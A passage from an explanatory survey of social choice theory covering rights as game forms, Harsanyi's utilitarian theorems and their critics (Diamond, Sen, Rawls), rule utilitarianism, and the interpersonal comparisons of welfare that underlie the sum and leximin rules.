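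Pattanaik and Xu support the game-form approach but think it leaves out people's motives. It works well for a right not to be arrested without a warrant, because the police must not make such an arrest for any reason. It works less well for the right to choose one's religion, because an employer may be allowed to fire a worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. The same firing can therefore respect the worker's right or violate it, depending on the employer's motive. Pattanaik and Xu think nearly all rights to do something raise this problem, because they protect people from punishment for doing it.

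### The conflict returns as a prisoner's dilemma

Even if game forms describe rights correctly, people who exercise their rights can still end up with a result that they all like less than another. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have their own copy of the book, so that each can decide for himself whether to read it. There are now four possible outcomes, because they can both read it:

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
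|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude's fourth choice, Lewd's first | Second choice of both |
| Prude doesn't read | Third choice of both | Prude's first choice, Lewd's fourth |

Whatever the other does, Prude is happier not reading the book and Lewd is happier reading it. So Lewd reads his copy and Prude leaves his unopened. Neither man has done anything impermissible, but both would have preferred Prude to be the only reader.

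Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Here, Lewd "confesses" by reading the book and Prude by refusing to read it.

The two men could escape the dilemma by signing a binding contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. This is Gibbard's bargain with the added requirement that both men consent. Enforcing it may still require a court to make Prude read the book against his will, or to stop Lewd from reading it in his own home. Whether a liberal accepts this depends on whether they think people should be free to sign away their right to choose what they read.

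A game form can represent either view, because it can make breaking the contract permissible or impermissible. But we have to decide which before we can write down the game form. In his 1992 reply to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, Sen asked how a society determines which strategies are admissible. If its members disagree about that, they again need a way to combine their views.

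## Do rationality and unanimity lead to utilitarianism?

Arrow and Sen each began with a few modest-looking conditions and proved that no rule can meet them all. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a positive result from conditions that look just as modest. If everyone has rational preferences about risky prospects, and a rational judge of what is best for society never overrides a unanimous preference, the judge must rank options by adding up people's utilities. This comes close to *utilitarianism*, the view that the best state of society is the one with the greatest total welfare.

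Earlier utilitarians had offered little argument for adding. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person affected, but never explained why. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call Harsanyi's attempt to provide a justification a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

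### The Chairperson

Peterson's version of the argument, as Osborne's slides *Social Choice Theory* summarise it, introduces a *Chairperson* who ranks all the options from a moral point of view. She may be a member of the society herself, in which case she has two rankings, one of what she wants for herself and another of what she thinks best for society. We don't need to know how she arrives at the moral ranking, as long as three premises hold:

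- *Individual rationality*: each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- *Rationality of social preferences*: the Chairperson's moral ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- *Strong Pareto*: if someone prefers *a* to *b* and no one prefers *b* to *a*, the Chairperson prefers *a* to *b*; if everyone is indifferent, so is she.

The four axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth axiom, usually called independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change how the two compare. It is different from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by *expected utility*,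 the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Harsanyi's first theorem is that, given the three premises, the Chairperson's utility for any option *a* is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W*(*a*) = *α*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *α*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*), where every weight *α* is positive.

Harsanyi's own proof in 1955 assumed only the part of strong Pareto that concerns indifference, so it allowed weights of zero or less.

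The slides illustrate the result with a society in which one person wants a high tax rate and everyone else wants a low one. Suppose there are 100 people with equal weights. If the high rate raises the one person's utility by 1,000 and lowers everyone else's by 10, the high rate wins by 1,000 to 990. A rule that uses only rankings can't take the sizes of these gains and losses into account, and Harsanyi rejected Arrow's view that rankings are all we have. He also proved less than Arrow asked for, because his theorem concerns one society with one set of preferences and doesn't specify how the weights should change if the preferences do.

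### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the central step by dividing fruit between two people, and it works equally well with holidays. Suppose the Chairperson can send Megan on a free trip, or Joe, or both, or neither, and each of them cares only about their own trip. She considers two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Megan and Joe both go | Neither goes |
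| Second lottery | Only Megan goes | Only Joe goes |

Megan and Joe each have a 50 per cent chance of going in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. By strong Pareto, the Chairperson is indifferent too. Since she ranks lotteries by expected utility, half her utility for "both" plus half her utility for "neither" must equal half her utility for "only Megan" plus half her utility for "only Joe". If we set her utility for "neither" at 0, her utility for sending both is the sum of her utilities for sending each alone.

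The general proof takes four steps.

1. *Only individual utilities matter.* If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the Chairperson is too. Her utility for a prospect is therefore some function *f* of the list of individual utilities.
2. *The function scales.* Choose one option as the status quo, and set everyone's utility for it at 0, including the Chairperson's. A lottery that leads to some other option with probability *p*, and otherwise to the status quo, multiplies every individual's utility for that option by *p*. It does the same to the Chairperson's utility, so *f*(*pu*) = *p* × *f*(*u*), where *u* is the list of utilities.
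3. *The function adds.* A coin toss between options with utilities *u* and *v* gives the individuals ½*u* + ½*v*, and gives the Chairperson ½*f*(*u*) + ½*f*(*v*). By step 2, it follows that *f*(*u* + *v*) = *f*(*u*) + *f*(*v*).
4. *The function is a weighted sum.* By step 3, we can find the Chairperson's utility by taking one person at a time and adding up the results. Each person's weight is her utility for an option that gives that person a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. The weight is positive, because one person prefers that option to the status quo and nobody objects.

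The last step assumes that we can change one person's situation while leaving everyone else's alone. Harsanyi's proof relied on this assumption, but he stated it explicitly only in 1992, after Michael Resnik had pointed it out in 1983. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original theorem holds without the assumption, but that the weights may then not be unique. They find the assumption harmless, since ethics can consider merely possible cases.

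### Equal weights

A Chairperson who gives Megan a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 meets all three premises, because she still follows every unanimous preference. The weights mean nothing by themselves, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary.

The second theorem in the slides therefore adds a premise called *equal treatment*. If the Chairperson judges that everyone's utilities are in equal units, she must give everyone the same weight. The conclusion that *α*₁ = *α*₂ = … = *α*ₙ nearly restates this premise. Harsanyi's own version requires the Chairperson's formula to treat everyone's utilities symmetrically. If Megan has a utility of 1 and Joe has 0, swapping their utilities must not change the Chairperson's utility, so their weights must be equal.

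The mathematics is trivial, but the premise contains two substantial claims. One is that we can meaningfully compare a unit of Megan's utility with a unit of Joe's, which many economists of Arrow's generation denied. The other is that equal gains matter equally, whoever receives them. An aristocrat who thinks a duke's pleasures matter more than a gardener's can have consistent preferences and respect every unanimous wish, so we need a moral commitment to equality to reject his view.

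In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi accepted that rationality alone doesn't commit anyone to a humanitarian morality. He thought rational argument could show only what people should do if they want to serve the common interest, or to act in ways an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve of.

### Diamond's objection

Suppose Megan and Joe need the same medicine equally badly, and there is only one dose. The Chairperson can give it to Megan or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Most people would say that tossing the coin is fairer. But if each of the two results has a utility of 1 for the Chairperson, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the medicine to Megan.

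The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case against Harsanyi in 1967. The result comes from requiring the Chairperson to satisfy the axiom about mixing lotteries. She thinks it equally good for Megan or Joe to have the medicine, so she must be indifferent to replacing half of Megan's chance with a chance for Joe. Strong Pareto doesn't produce this result, because it doesn't apply when Megan prefers one option and Joe the other. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society, because he thought society could care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself.

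Harsanyi saw no reason for the exception. He argued that we should be at least as rational when we decide what is good for society as when we look after ourselves. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he defended the axioms as inescapable for policy decisions. But the two situations differ. If Megan likes two desserts equally, she gains nothing by tossing a coin, because neither dessert has a claim to be eaten. Tossing a coin for the medicine gives some recognition to Joe's claim to it.

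A Chairperson who prefers to toss also faces a puzzle about consistency. Suppose she tosses the coin and Megan wins. She can now give Megan the medicine or toss again. If she always prefers tossing, she'll never hand it over. The natural answer is that Joe has had his chance, so giving Megan the medicine after a toss differs from giving it to her without one. But if those are different outcomes, the Chairperson can rank one above the other without violating any axiom.

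This answer keeps the rationality premise but makes strong Pareto harder to accept. If nobody cares whether Megan gets the medicine with or without a toss, strong Pareto requires the Chairperson to be indifferent too. She can prefer the toss only if somebody does, for instance because Joe minds being passed over. Someone who thinks the toss would be fairer even if neither Megan nor Joe cared about it still has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

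### Unanimous preferences about risk

Diamond's objection concerns equal chances, but people who care about equal results can object too, using the two lotteries over holidays. In the first lottery, Megan and Joe are certain to end up equal, while in the second, one of them is certain to get a trip that the other doesn't. An egalitarian may prefer the first lottery even though Megan and Joe are indifferent between the two. If so, the argument for adding their utilities fails at its central step.

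The egalitarian may even oppose a unanimous preference. Suppose Megan and Joe can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Each can expect 5.5 from the toss, so if they care only about their own expected welfare, both prefer it. But the Chairperson knows that the toss will leave one of them with nothing. If she knew how the coin would land, she might well choose 5 each over 11 for one and 0 for the other. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that she should decide as she would with full information. It is strange to choose the toss only because she doesn't yet know who will lose.

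A defender of Pareto can reply that the loser agreed to the gamble and so has no complaint. This reply is good if Megan and Joe chose the gamble themselves. The reply is less convincing when a government imposes the gamble because it calculates that everyone would have accepted.

People's unanimous preferences can also rest on conflicting beliefs, as with the two duellists who each expected to win. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish situations where everyone uses the same probabilities, such as roulette, from those where people must form their own, such as a horse race. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the first kind of situation but does not extend to the second.

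To see why, suppose Megan thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent, while Joe thinks it is 20 per cent. Megan considers a prospect that gives her 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise exactly as good as 0.8 units for certain. If neither option affects Joe, strong Pareto requires the Chairperson to agree with Megan, which she can do only if she also thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent. But by the same argument, she must think it is 20 per cent to agree with Joe about a prospect that affects only him. She can't believe both, so she must either stop ranking prospects by expected utility or sometimes disregard people's unanimous preferences about them.

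Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont favour disregarding them, on the grounds that people have the final say over their tastes but not over matters of fact. Harsanyi might have replied that he counted only people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This would remove many disagreements about probabilities, but the Chairperson would then be deferring to a unanimity that doesn't yet exist.

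The Chairperson could also apply strong Pareto only to outcomes that are certain. Her utility would still depend only on the individuals' utilities, but steps 2 and 3 of the proof would no longer work. She could then use any formula that increases with each person's utility, including many that favour equality.

### Are these utilities a measure of welfare?

Even if we accept all the premises, the theorem supports adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from people's choices between lotteries. But utilitarians want to add up welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not shown the two to be the same, and John Weymark later developed the objection.

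Suppose we have some other way to measure welfare, and each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility turns out to be the square root of their welfare. The two measures rank outcomes for each person in the same order, but they give different totals:

| | Megan's welfare | Joe's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Unequal division | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

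A utilitarian prefers the unequal division because it contains more welfare, but Harsanyi's Chairperson prefers the equal one because adding up square roots gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. This makes her a *prioritarian*. The axioms allow this, since people with these utilities are only being cautious about their own welfare. For example, each would be indifferent between 4 units for certain and a coin toss between 16 and 0, although the toss gives them 8 units on average.

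Harsanyi thought that choices between lotteries are good evidence of how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to him about a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car. If someone risks her life to escape from a government that denied her a university education, the education must matter a great deal to her, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving it high priority. But another person might want an education just as much and be more frightened of the border guards. Harsanyi's method would assign her a smaller utility for it, though it isn't obvious that the education would do her less good.

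When Sen pressed the point, Harsanyi replied that their disagreement was only about words. If we choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of utilities, he said, we are acting as utilitarians, and refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi misunderstood Sen's question but was right not to be troubled by it.

Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" may not have referred to any one quantity. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, they might mean that it has twice the volume, twice the side length or twice the area on each face, and there is no fact about which is correct until we choose a measure. She thinks the same is true of the claim that one improvement in someone's life is twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to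 choose a measure based on lotteries and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on that measure.

Other measures exist. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. If someone says that two years with a bad back are as good as one healthy year, this method gives life with a bad back a value of 0.5. The same person might refuse an operation with a 30 per cent risk of death, which suggests a value above 0.7 on the lottery scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the method based on years also makes an assumption, that each extra year of life is worth as much as the last. If we have no reason to regard either number as the true one, Greaves's reply is strong. But Sen thought that introspection gives us a grasp of how large differences in welfare are, and anyone who agrees with him will think that Harsanyi still has to justify using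 the lottery scale.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem matters even if Sen is right, because it links our attitudes to risk with our attitudes to inequality. In the square-root example, each person considers 4 units for certain just as good as a coin toss between 16 and 0. The Chairperson must then judge that a society where two people have 4 units each is just as good as one where one person has 16 and the other has 0. If people were neutral about risks to their own welfare, she would have to be neutral about inequality too. One could therefore defend utilitarianism by arguing that people should always maximise their expected welfare. But then staking everything you have on a fair double-or-nothing bet would be as good for you as keeping it, which few people believe.

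### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had already published a different argument in 1953. If a millionaire prefers capitalism because it has made him rich, he is expressing a personal preference. But suppose he had to choose between capitalism and socialism knowing only that he would have an equal chance of being anyone under either system. Harsanyi thought the millionaire's choice would then be a moral judgement, because self-interest could no longer affect it.

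This hypothetical chooser is the *impartial observer*. When he imagines being Megan, he must adopt her tastes as well as her circumstances, so that he ranks prospects for her exactly as she would. If he satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, he will choose the society with the highest expected utility. In a society of *n* people, this is the average of their utilities:

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

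Ranking societies by the average gives the same result as ranking them by the total, provided they have the same number of people.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in it, but he reached a very different conclusion. Suppose the choice is between two societies whose members fall into three equal groups:

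| | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second society | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

Harsanyi's observer chooses the second society. Rawls's choosers follow the *maximin* rule, which selects the option with the best worst result, so they choose the first.

Rawls objected to several parts of Harsanyi's argument. He argued that someone who doesn't know who he will be has no evidence that he is equally likely to be anyone, and so no basis for calculating an average. He also doubted that attitudes to gambling have any moral significance, and questioned whether an observer who sets aside all his own preferences is still a particular person with a point of view. Mongin and Pivato take this last problem seriously. They suggest that Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's features, but presumably not all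 of them.

In reply, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would turn down a much better job if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash. A society that followed it would sacrifice any benefit to people who are healthy, talented or well off for the smallest gain to the worst off. Rawls answered that maximin was suited only to the unusual choice behind the veil, where people must settle the basic terms of their society without knowing any probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find Harsanyi more persuasive. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, which Rawls and Harsanyi each expressed through their choice of decision rule.

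Harsanyi's criticism of maximin is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the observer should maximise average welfare. There are many views in between. An observer with the square-root utilities above would risk a bad position for a large enough gain, while still giving extra weight to the worst off. According to Mongin and Pivato, Prasanta Pattanaik made the related point in 1968 that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so different impartial observers could rank the same societies differently.

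The assumption of equal chances raises a similar difficulty. If the observer has to form his own probabilities, they may not be equal, and two observers may disagree. Stipulating that the probabilities must be equal because everyone matters equally adds a moral premise to an argument that was supposed to derive fair treatment from ignorance and rational choice.

### An argument without lotteries

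Harsanyi also endorsed an argument that doesn't use probability, based on a result that Marcus Fleming published in 1952. Its main premise, *separability*, is that if two options differ only in how they affect two people, which option is better doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is.

With at least three people and some technical assumptions, this is enough to construct utilities that we can add up to compare options. We choose a small benefit to Megan as our unit. We then find a benefit to Joe that would be exactly as good, then a further benefit to him that would also be as good, and so on, until we have divided everything he has into steps of equal moral value. We do the same for Nick, and use one of Joe's steps to measure the rest of what Megan has. Because of separability, a step has the same value however well off the others are, so exchanging one of Joe's steps for one of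 Nick's makes things neither better nor worse. The better option is therefore the one with more steps in total.

This avoids Diamond's objection and the problem of conflicting beliefs, but not the objection about equality. Someone who dislikes inequality may think it matters whether Joe's gain brings him level with most people or puts him further ahead of them, and so may reject separability. The argument also gives no reason to think each step contains the same amount of welfare. A prioritarian who adds up square roots accepts separability too, and can say that a step contains more welfare for someone who is already well off.

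### The transplant case

Osborne's slides include a standard objection to utilitarianism. In it, a doctor could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting her organs, and nobody would lose confidence in the health service. If everyone's life has the same utility, five lives outweigh one, so utilitarianism apparently implies that the doctor should kill her.

Harsanyi's theorems don't establish utilitarianism on their own. Greaves separates utilitarianism into an account of welfare, the claim that we should add welfare up, and the claim that people ought to bring about the best available outcome. The theorems support at most the claim about adding welfare. Someone could agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that a doctor may kill one person to save five. But Harsanyi was also a utilitarian about action, so he needed an answer to such cases.

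Harsanyi's answer was *rule utilitarianism*. Under *act utilitarianism*, we judge each act by its own effect on social utility. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), he instead defines a right action as one that follows the correct moral rule, the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations.

Harsanyi worked out the difference between act and rule utilitarianism in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), and he published a chapter with the same title in Gottinger and Leinfellner's collection the following year. An act utilitarian treats other people's behaviour as given and asks what she should do. A rule utilitarian asks what all rule utilitarians should do, knowing that they will all do the same thing.

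Harsanyi illustrated this with a vote in which 1,000 people support a measure and 800 oppose it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. If the 800 opponents are sure to vote, an act utilitarian who supports the measure will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to do so, because only then would her vote decide the result. This is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians choose between everyone voting and no one voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

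He thought the effects of rules on people's expectations and incentives were even more important. If a moral rule allowed people to break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good, nobody could rely on promises, and people would stop doing useful things in exchange for them. A single broken promise does little of this harm, so an act utilitarian largely overlooks it.

The same reasoning applies to the doctor. If the rule allowed doctors to kill a patient whenever her organs would save more people, healthy people would avoid hospitals, and some would die of illnesses that a doctor could have treated. In the objection, this particular killing has no such effects, but Harsanyi evaluated the rule across all the cases it covers. He also assumed that everyone would know the rule, since anyone could in principle work it out. A rule that let doctors kill only when nobody would find out would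 therefore frighten patients just as much.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism differently. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, he argues that we should teach people simple principles that work well in the cases they are likely to meet, and teach them so firmly that people feel great repugnance at breaking them. Far-fetched examples should have almost no influence on which principles we choose. Unlike Harsanyi, Hare accepts that breaking a good principle could occasionally be right. He says that in some unusual cases only a bad person would do the right thing, so a good doctor would refuse to kill even if killing were right.

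Both answers explain why doctors shouldn't think like act utilitarians in ordinary life, but they are less satisfying for a doctor who is actually in the situation described. She can see that breaking the rule would save more lives, and if the rule's only purpose is to promote welfare, it is hard to explain why she should follow it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists this standard objection as "rule worship". If she instead adds an exception for cases like hers, and another for each new case, her rules may recommend the same acts as act utilitarianism. Harsanyi argued that the two theories still differ, because everyone would know about the exceptions and respond to them.

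His reply protects the patient only because a rule that allowed doctors to kill her would frighten others away from hospitals. If people were less easily frightened, the best rule might allow the killing.

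## Can one person's gain be compared with another's?

Suppose we have measured how well off Megan and Joe would be under two policies, *x* and *y*.

| | Megan | Joe | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| *y* | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Total welfare is higher under *x* (11) than under *y* (8), so the utilitarian sum ranks *x* first. The *worst-off rule*, which ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person under each, ranks *y* first, because the lowest welfare level is 4 under *y* and 1 under *x*.

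Multiplying Joe's numbers by five gives him 5 under *x* and 20 under *y*. Policy *y* then has the higher sum, 24 to 15, and *x* is better under the worst-off rule, 5 to 4. Both results have reversed, although Joe's life under each policy hasn't changed.

As we saw earlier, we can't learn which scale is right by offering Joe lotteries, and Harsanyi's argument for equal weights assumes equal units.

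### What each kind of comparison makes possible

In 1970 Sen developed a framework that separates what we can compare about people's welfare from how we should rank outcomes. The encyclopedia entry *Social Choice Theory* explains that rules in this framework take everyone's welfare numbers as input, whereas Arrow's took only rankings. We decide which rescalings leave the information in those numbers unchanged, and require the rule to give the same social ranking after any of them, just as converting everyone's height from centimetres to inches doesn't change who is tallest. The more rescalings we permit, the less information the numbers contain, and the fewer rules we can use.

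| What we can compare between people | Rescalings that must leave the social ranking the same | Rules that become available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any that preserve each person's own ranking, even if they differ from person to person | Only dictatorships, given Arrow's other conditions |
| Levels of welfare | Any that preserve order, if we apply the same one to everyone | The worst-off rule and its refinement, leximin |
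| Gains and losses | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, then adding a constant that can differ from person to person | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, then adding the same constant | All of the rules in the two rows above |

Arrow's conditions carry over, except that independence of irrelevant alternatives now requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on everyone's welfare numbers for those two.

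In the first case Arrow's result returns, and Sen showed that it returns even if we use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With these utilities we can say that one of Megan's gains is twice as large as another, but only if we compare at least three options. With only two options, we can turn her utilities of 10 and 4 into 2 and 1, or into any other pair in the same order, by choosing a new zero and unit. Independence requires us to rank options two at a time, so we can use only the information about which of the two she prefers.

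If we can compare only levels, we can say that Joe is worse off under *x* than Megan is under *y*, but not how much worse off. We could then replace Megan's 10 with a 5 and leave the other three numbers alone, because all four would stay in the same order. The worst-off rule would still favour *y*, but the sum would switch from favouring *x* to favouring *y*, by 8 to 6, so we can't use the sum.

If we can compare only gains and losses, we can say that Megan loses twice as much as Joe gains when we move from *x* to *y*, but not who is better off. We could then add 4 to both of Joe's numbers without changing his gain, giving him 5 under *x* and 8 under *y*. The sum would still be 3 points higher under *x*, but the worst-off rule would now give *x* instead of *y*, so we can't use that rule when we can compare only gains and losses.

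*Leximin*, a refined version of the worst-off rule, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person in each option, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Suppose one option gives Joe 1 and Megan 5, and another gives Joe 1 and Megan 9. The worst-off rule ranks them equally, which violates strong Pareto because Megan prefers the second and Joe is indifferent. Leximin ranks the second option higher.

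We can avoid Arrow's result with even less information. Suppose we know only whether each person is above or below some threshold, such as a poverty line. A government could then rank policies by how many people fall below the line, and break ties by one fixed person's preferences. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but it treats someone just below the line the same as someone who is starving.

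### The sum and the worst-off rule

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which conditions lead to each rule. They assumed that the rule accepts every possible set of welfare numbers and always produces an ordering. They proved that the sum is the only such rule that meets four further conditions: independence, strong Pareto, *anonymity* (if people exchange positions, the social ranking stays the same) and the requirement that only gains and losses can be compared between people.

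We can follow their proof with Megan and Joe. To compare *x* with *y*, we introduce a third option, *z*, which gives Megan 4 and Joe 7, the same total as *x*.

1. Anonymity, together with independence and strong Pareto, means it doesn't matter who gets which amount. We can therefore write each option's numbers from smallest to largest, as 1 and 10 for *x*, and 4 and 7 for *z*.
2. We can subtract a different constant from each person's numbers, as long as we subtract the same one under both options. We take 1 from the first number in each list and 7 from the second. That leaves 0 and 3 for *x*, and 3 and 0 for *z*.
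3. If we put these in order again, both lists are 0 and 3. So *x* and *z* are equally good.
4. Megan gets 4 under both *z* and *y*, while Joe gets 7 under *z* and only 4 under *y*. By strong Pareto *z* is better than *y*, and so *x* is better than *y* too.

The same steps work for any two options. Those with equal totals tie, and otherwise the one with the larger total wins.

To derive leximin, d'Aspremont and Gevers kept independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, but assumed that only welfare levels are comparable. They also added a version of Fleming's separability premise, under which the welfare of people with nothing at stake doesn't affect the social ranking. Their final condition, *minimal equity*, excludes leximax, the mirror image of leximin that gives priority to the best-off person.

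To see why these conditions lead to such a one-sided rule, suppose that a policy *w* gives Megan 5 and Joe 4. Compared with *x*, Joe gains 3 units (from 1 to 4) and Megan loses 5 (from 10 to 5), and she is better off than he is either way. If we can compare only levels, all that matters is the order of these four numbers. The order is the same when Joe rises from 1 to 1.1 and Megan falls from 1,000 to 2, so a rule that favors Joe in the first case must also favor him in the second.

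So in every conflict of this kind between two people, the rule must either always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. Minimal equity excludes the second possibility. In a larger group, the worst-off person's preference prevails even when everyone better off disagrees. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to dictatorship, except that the power belongs to a rank rather than a named individual. They call Harsanyi's examples against such priority cogent, but accept that some people may find the priority appealing.

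The sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the only condition that separates it from leximin is the one about which rescalings must leave the social ranking unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once we allow comparisons between people at all, it is natural to assume that we can compare both levels and gains. If they are right, leximin is not safer just because it needs no comparisons of gains, and utilitarians and followers of Rawls disagree about more than what we can measure.

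According to *Social Choice Theory*, Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, under that assumption and the other conditions, every rule is either leximin or ranks options by their totals whenever the totals differ. So even with both kinds of comparison, we have to choose between leximin and the sum on moral grounds. Assuming that only gains are comparable already involves a moral choice, because it prevents the rule from considering who is badly off. If we can tell that Joe is worse off than Megan, we need a reason to ignore that difference.

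The prioritarian view needs even more information. In the earlier example, adding up the square roots of people's welfare favoured an equal division of 4 units each over 9 units for Megan and 0 for Joe. If we add 100 to every welfare number, the unequal division wins, by about 20.44 to 20.40. A prioritarian of this kind therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero, as well as comparable levels and gains.

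### Robbins's denial

All these results begin with an assumption about which comparisons are possible. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, complains that Sen's approach doesn't explain what the comparisons are supposed to mean. He says that much of his own earlier work had the same weakness.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins took the most restrictive position. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes it as limiting welfare economics to cases where one policy is better for some people and worse for none. On this view, any other choice between policies is a political question, on which economists have no special authority.

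Robbins's position relies on the standard that Arrow thought too weak to guide policy. An economist who followed it could recommend neither *x* nor *y*, even if *y* saved Joe's life and left Megan a hundredth of a unit worse off.

One way to compare the strength of people's preferences is to measure them in money. A government could ask people to bid for the policies they want. But a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Megan might bid $1,000 to keep a bus route off her street, while Joe, who needs the bus to get to work, can afford to bid only $200. As Pivato points out, a wealthy minority could buy the policy it prefers.

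### Setting the best option at 1 and the worst at 0

Another proposal is to give each person's favourite option a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0, use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the options in between, and then add up everyone's utilities for each option. The method therefore uses only information about each person separately.

Suppose a hospital has enough money either to treat Megan's severe chronic pain or to repaint Joe's and Nick's rooms. Joe and Nick would slightly prefer new paint, and each of the three cares only about their own situation.

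| | Megan | Joe | Nick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the pain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repaint the rooms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Repainting wins, because the method makes Joe's slight preference for paint as large as Megan's need for treatment.

We might try to fix this by adding more options, such as one in which all three are in severe pain and no one does any painting. For Megan this is as bad as not being treated, so her numbers don't change. But it becomes the worst option for Joe and Nick, who might now put their unpainted rooms at 0.99. Treating Megan's pain then wins by 2.98 to 2.

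We get the right result this time because severe pain is about equally bad for all three of them. If we chose different extremes, such as a disappointing meal for Joe and torture for Megan, the numbers would again be misleading. To choose a suitable list of options, we need to know which outcomes are about equally good or bad for different people, and this is the kind of comparison the method was supposed to avoid.

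The ranking of treatment against paint also depends on a third option, which violates independence. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that if we weaken or drop independence, a voting procedure can generate comparisons of utility as a by-product. They think the resulting ranking is unlikely to be adequate for judging how good the options are.

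*Social Choice Theory* raises a similar problem about expensive tastes. One person is satisfied with cheap food, while another is satisfied only with caviar. If we say that both have reached the top of their scales, we treat them as equally well off. A government that used those scales to help the worst off might then buy caviar for the second person.

The zero–one scale is easier to defend as a way of giving voters equal influence. Members of a club may reasonably decide that nobody gets extra votes for having strong feelings. But then the numbers measure each member's share of power, and we shouldn't treat the total as a measure of how much good a decision does.

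### Asking people for ratings

In some voting methods, people rate or grade the options directly. Under *majority judgment*, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, voters grade each option, and its overall grade is the median, the middle grade when they are ordered from best to worst.

| | Megan | Joe | Nick | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acapulco | A | D | C | C |
| Belize | B | B | D | B |

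Belize wins. But suppose Nick grades more generously, giving an A where he now gives a C, and a B where he now gives a D. Acapulco's grades become A, D and A, with a median of A, while Belize gets three Bs. Acapulco then wins, although Nick's opinion of the two places may not have changed. *Social Choice Theory* therefore describes ensuring that grades mean the same thing to every voter as the main challenge for grading methods.

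The system described in *Utilitarian Social Choice* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, faces the same challenge. It takes "utilitarian ratings" from each person and produces a complete ranking. Ratings can contain more information than rankings, but a rule can use that extra information to weigh one voter against another only if a given rating means roughly the same for both.

### Measuring goods instead of welfare

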